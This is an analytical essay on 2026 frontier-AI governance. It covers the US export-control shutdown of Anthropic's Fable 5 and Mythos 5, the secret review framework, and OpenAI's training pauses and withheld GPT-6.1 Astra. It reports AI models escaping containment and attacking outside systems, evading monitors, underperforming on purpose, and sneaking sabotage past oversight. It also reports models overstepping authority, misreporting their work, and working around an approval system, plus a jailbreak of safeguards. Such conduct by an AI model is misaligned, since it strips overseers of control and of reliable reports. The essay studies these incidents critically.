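Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released them, the US government overrode the company's decision about who could use them. Its order took both models offline worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such an intervention.

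### A voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability.

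Axios reported in May that an earlier draft had asked for at least 90 days before public release. Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

Section 3(c) says nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing new models. Another clause says the order gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer declines to join.

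The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models before release. Soon after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

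The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised expanded early access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for government tests.

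The government could take the models offline only because Anthropic had not published their weights.

### How serious was the weakness?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

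Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and disagreed that it justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that the same standard would prevent any developer from releasing a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind. In Anthropic's later tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

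If those results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The government's best argument is that officials had to act before anyone knew how far the weakness went. A trick that unlocks one minor task may be the first sign of one that unlocks everything, and Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal trick eventually. A senior official also told Politico that the order was a last resort and that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, a remark the Atlantic Council quotes. If that is accurate, the dispute was partly about how Anthropic responded to the warning,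 but its response is hard to judge without knowing what the officials asked for.

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, users lost some useful help so that Fable 5 would refuse work that weaker models still do. The shutdown also harmed security, because allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems and suddenly lost access to it.

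### Export controls on a hosted model

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to particular countries, buyers or uses. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", which is why the order applied inside Anthropic's offices.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for the order. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has fairly regularly sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually naming Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons programmes.

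The letter to Anthropic named no suspect customer and covered every foreigner. It also covered use of the models, which is not an ordinary transfer because the weights of a hosted model stay on the server. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to mere use.

Accounts of the legal basis differ. Just Security, whose analysis came out before the letter's contents were known, inferred that the order relied on the power over weapons of mass destruction. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* refers to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Bloomberg's account is the most reliable because Bloomberg had seen the letter. It reported that the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

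There is a reasonable argument for the government's position. The Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, so its authority can extend to software. If a foreign intelligence officer gets a model to write a working attack, the attack crosses the border even though the weights do not. But this argument supports restricting certain users or answers much more than it supports stopping a student in Canada from asking for help with an essay. The Atlantic Council also objects that the department did not tie its order to any specific prohibited use.

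Lutnick could use the 2018 act without breaking the executive order's terms, although he plainly departed from its spirit. Section 3(c) of the order provides only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves the powers departments already have by law.

The outcome of a constitutional challenge would also be uncertain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and the department withdrew it after 18 days, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

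### GPT-5.6 and the licensing debate

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back, it launched the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but thought cooperating was the best way to get a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

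Before the GPT-5.6 case, people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the case showed it was not, since another company also had to wait for approval.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. OpenAI agreed to a request, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the system covers, who has seen its rules, and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

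Critics on the right largely agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author argued when Trump signed the order that it really created an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared a policy more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's, which Trump had repealed.

"Licensing" is accurate for Fable 5, because Lutnick's letter demanded a licence. For GPT-5.6, it describes what would probably have happened if OpenAI had refused. Nobody has tested this, and OpenAI might have launched without trouble. But a company about to spend heavily on a launch has little reason to take that risk, so an untested threat can lead it to comply just as a written rule would.

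### The secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies and told them the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, based on leaked details, that the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". In September, a source still summarised the definition for Axios as "you know what I mean". Leaving out open models is a strange choice on safety grounds, because an open release is the only kind that nobody can reverse.

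CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that companies do not have to say whether they took part and that nobody has to publish the results. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check what the reviewers tested.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of records. The framework takes up seven pages, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners more than a month before they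 had a finished framework. The list also undermines the idea that the government only tests models and gives advice.

The White House said that parts of its testing had to stay secret. Secrecy is reasonable for the tests themselves, because adversaries could learn from a published list of dangerous tasks which abilities officials fear most. But protecting the tests is a poor reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the length of a review. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson who went further, telling reporters that the government would not necessarily share even unclassified material.

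Politico reported that the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Keeping models from another capable tester makes it more likely that a danger will be missed.

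On 29 September Trump met the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House, and they signed a voluntary accord. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to stop those systems from breaking into others. Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies for policing themselves and had promised earlier that day not to limit AI development. None of this removed the power Lutnick had used in June, so a company that signed the accord could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

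### What the law requires at release

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on releasing frontier models, but Congress has not. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* summarises their main requirements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish transparency reports that include risk assessments, to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and adds security and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".

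California's SB 53 and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, work mainly through disclosure. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks SB 53, but neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A company could therefore publish an alarming risk assessment in California and release the model the same day.

The EU also requires no licence before release, but under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August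 2026.

The EU therefore could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June. In a similar situation now, the EU would probably move more slowly than Lutnick did, but the company would learn the case against it and could reply before any fine.

### Criteria, reasons, appeal and equal treatment

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear process that is set by law and based on technical facts. That standard is sensible, and a company should not have the final say on whether its own safeguards are good enough. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

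The June procedure fails on criteria because no published rule specified how serious a weakness had to be before the government would shut a model down. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. The government need not accept a scale written by the companies it regulates, but it could publish its own.

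The government also gave little explanation for imposing or lifting the controls. The letter gave no reasons, and Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that something reaches a user who should not have it. The phrase leaves unclear what had been wrong on 12 June and how the new classifier had fixed it.

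Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond what the act allows.

It is harder to tell whether the government treated companies equally. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order was another attempt to punish the company. The government also did not restrict the other models that could reportedly do the same things. But it lifted the controls fairly quickly, and it soon restrained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, which makes a pure vendetta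 unlikely. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order, backed by penalties, after customers had begun to rely on its model. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether this difference reflects the risk, the timing or the earlier dispute.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that the Commerce Department restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

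The time limit would have made no difference in June, since the controls lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have helped much more, because the evidence made public so far does not show broad, ongoing harm. Requiring one could delay the response to a real emergency by hours. But Lutnick's letter included detailed instructions on applying for a licence, and a paragraph explaining the danger would not have taken much longer to write.

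## OpenAI's training pauses and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic had released them. In the following months, OpenAI made its main decisions during training or at the point of release, and no government ordered them. Between late July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra despite its dangerous hacking ability, withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and then released GPT-6.2. It paused training because its models had escaped the isolated environments where it trained or tested them. The most serious of these incidents was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

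| Announced | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | What continued | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did | Meeting the controls |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks from late July | Research that OpenAI had cleared case by case | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
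| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Working safeguards and more evidence that the models behaved as intended |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Closing the security gap and testing the system again |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Use of GPT-6 Astra, and work on the underlying model | Meeting OpenAI's standard for public release |

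OpenAI set all these conditions itself and also judged when it had met them.

### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI first published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It has two capability thresholds. OpenAI can release a model that reaches "High" only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs strong safeguards during development, since a model that can hack without human help could do damage before release. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

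OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The model must be able either to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

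Accounts differ on what OpenAI's framework requires when a model reaches the threshold. Fortune (2026) described a commitment to pause the model's development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a duty to slow it until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted on the second reading. The milder rule protects less, but it gives the company less reason to deny that a model has reached the threshold. Williams and Freund saw the incentive to deny this as a weakness of Anthropic's old policy.

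On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. Much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, it treated the doubt as a reason to act, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. It also planned to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

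### The first pause

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates its start to late July, so the pause began before the Astra finding and the Critical threshold cannot have triggered it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen its training systems, and that explanation fits the dates better.

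Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and some runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of that. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish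 within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs and to collect more evidence of alignment. It restarted a large run on 28 August, apparently the same one, and reported this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). That post says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but it doesn't say what the smaller runs had shown about alignment, so readers have to trust the company on that point.

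The pause delayed large training runs but did not stop research in general. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached a record in mid-August, while the largest run was on hold. Many of these experiments may have been small, and OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delay. But AI agents were doing more and more of the research, and much of that work can continue while the biggest runs are paused.

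### Why GPT-6 Astra could launch

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test of its ability to write attacks, using 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

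The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered two ways such harm could happen: a malicious person might use the model in an attack, or the model might take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers are supposed to catch what the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defenders later. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it sold Fable 5 with filters and kept Mythos 5 for partners.

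OpenAI reported a test, based on the July attack, for harmful actions by the model itself. Models were given very hard hacking tasks, and the surrounding security systems contained tempting targets that a model might attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra's behaviour also drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol's.

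OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed the main weakness in the case for launching Astra, which was that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI pointed out that the model did this mostly when instructed to. But monitoring was supposed to be the backup if alignment failed, and on this evidence it had become less reliable at a time when the model had become better at hacking.

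OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both claims can be true, since a model may stay within limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another.

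Another possibility is that Astra recognised OpenAI's tests and behaved well for that reason. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that models increasingly spot artificial situations. It also describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These findings make it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it was being tested, though they may not hold for the next model.

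OpenAI had fair evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in situations resembling past failures. Whether that was enough for release depends on what "sufficiently" means. Nearly all the published comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model can behave considerably better than Sol and still be too dangerous to release, especially if it is also much better at hacking.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short to learn much from the first group, so this was hardly a staged release like GPT-2's.

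### The second pause

On 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. As quoted in India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the condition for resuming was that OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model that had got through the gap.

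A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's safety case for this run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and according to Mint the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. In August OpenAI had said that its staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, as seems right for a model reaching the internet from a sealed environment, either staff did not follow the procedure or the procedure did not work.

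Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI promised to continue only once its internal testing environment was secure enough to contain its models and it was monitoring them live. The same day, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power as a long-term aim, and said it was still working on a framework for them.

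Training resumed three days later, on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI's later findings suggest that it ended the first pause too early. After July, it cut many of the connections through which models in training might reach the internet but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI had also red-teamed its research systems during the first pause, perhaps less thoroughly or with weaker models, but it restarted its largest run with these weaknesses in place. It has since fixed them and decided to train its most capable models without internet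 access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

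### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved in OpenAI's own tests, and was not the model involved in the September escape.

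Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within what the user has authorised and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up at the first difficulty. If someone asks an agent to compile a sales report and a file it needs is locked, a lazy agent stops and hands over half a report, while an overly persistent one finds a colleague's password and opens the file. Most users would want the agent to look for another permitted source and then ask. Training that rewards finished reports encourages persistence, and it may also encourage using the colleague's password unless something penalises doing so.

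GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but overstepped more. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, summarising the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had and hadn't done.

The trade-off explains the overstepping better than it explains the false reports. An agent can work hard at a task and still describe its work honestly, so a developer should not have to choose between effort and honesty. Perhaps the same training had rewarded the model for appearing to finish. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

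OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less trustworthy, not because it crossed a capability threshold. The company had already released a Critical model that month. The decision was discretionary, like Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. That makes it better evidence of caution than the two pauses, which followed security failures that OpenAI could hardly have ignored. But Jain called the bar for release "extremely high" without defining it, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the model was from meeting it.

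### What had changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. So exceeding authorisation, at least, seems to have become less of a problem.

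The new models still had problems with honest reporting. In two tests they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent. This is a weaker remedy than changing the model, because instructions work only in the product that contains them. According to the models' system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and in some tests was better at evading monitors.

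OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 with a fault similar to one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The fault may well be much milder in GPT-6.2, since failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than misreporting what was done. This would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published GPT-6.1's scores next to the others.

OpenAI's procedures had changed more clearly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because that is when it is least sure of a model's alignment. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either body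 must review any particular model.

### The argument over pacing

By the autumn, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CBS News summarises his position as a call for the industry to "slow down" and submit its models to outside evaluation, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also called for common limits in November, when he published the company's perplexity figures.

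When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. By 2 September, Anthropic had disclosed that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

The argument for common limits starts from the problem Anthropic had raised in February, that a careful company falls behind if it stops alone. OpenAI's pauses tested this only mildly, because the first lasted two weeks and the second at most eleven days. OpenAI remained one of the leading companies. A six-month pause would be a stronger test, but no company has tried one.

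Opponents of a slowdown give different reasons. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". President Trump called such worries a "hoax". Others argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, accepted that caution was warranted but said the companies should manage any risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic".

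Huang and Trump were responding to the most extreme prediction, that of extinction. But a company has reason to pause training if its models keep breaking into other people's computers, whether or not it believes that prediction.

The argument about China is stronger, but it depends on the length of the pause. In August, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. Two-week pauses use up little of that lead, but a half-year pause could use up all of it. A limit that only American companies accepted would not solve this problem.

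OpenAI's actions offer a test of Sacks' view. The company stopped training twice and cancelled a launch without a regulator forcing it to. But its August repairs failed within about five weeks, and METR and Redwood found holes in its monitoring that it had missed. A company that manages its own risks seems able to react to an incident it has noticed, but it is worse at judging when the repair is finished and has a strong commercial reason to decide that the repair is complete.

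The main practical question about pacing is who decides that training can resume. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Altman made a milder offer on 12 September, when he promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already made the same promise.

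On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can have access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of run OpenAI had put on hold in August. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

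In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements give them less than employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

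The agreements provide for assessment and publication, which is enough to expose a badly run training programme. But OpenAI still decides whether to continue, so an evaluator who finds a serious weakness mid-run has to persuade the company to stop.

Common limits would also need a common measure. Perplexity, one of the measures Pachocki suggested, reflects pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that OpenAI stopped during its pauses. Two companies could therefore keep to the same perplexity limit while one did much more reinforcement learning. For this danger, the most useful additional measures would probably cover hacking ability and how well a company can contain its models, though both are harder to quantify.

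### Keeping a model internal

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

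The events of the summer support Anthropic's claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never released and was running with reduced safeguards for a test. The model that got out in September was also internal. In another case, OpenAI says it paused its staff's use of a new model because the model worked around the system for approving its actions. It took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

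These cases show that internal models can do harm, but they are poor evidence that internal use is more dangerous than release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* observes that the known incidents came mostly from internal evaluations rather than from customers. This is partly because evaluators remove safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI has also been searching its own records since July, and comparable incidents among millions of customers might be harder to find.

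Before launching Astra, OpenAI considered both misuse by malicious users and harmful actions that the model might take unasked. Keeping a model internal largely prevents misuse, except by dishonest employees and thieves. This greatly reduces the risk from a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon. But it does not by itself stop a model from taking harmful actions unasked, and such a model could still damage the company's own code or the training of its successor.

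OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this distinction badly. The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work, faults that matter as much inside the company as outside it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe in either case, but he applied the "extremely high bar" to what it ships to users. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. If OpenAI's staff used the model for real work, withholding it protected customers but left the company exposed to the same risk.

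Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits if people conclude from its claim that it might as well release them. That conclusion does not follow, because release adds the risk of misuse to whatever risk already exists inside the company. If an internal model is too dangerous to use, the company can cut it off from tools and the internet, stop using it, or abandon it, as OpenAI did with the model that escaped in September.

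One safety advantage of releasing a model is that release usually brings disclosure. The public learned that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors because OpenAI disclosed this at launch. A company that kept its best models internal would have no launch at which to publish a system card. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some unreleased models, and the new evaluators at OpenAI will see others. If companies start keeping their strongest models internal, reports like these may be the only way outsiders can learn what the models can do.

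## How the decisions meet anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion

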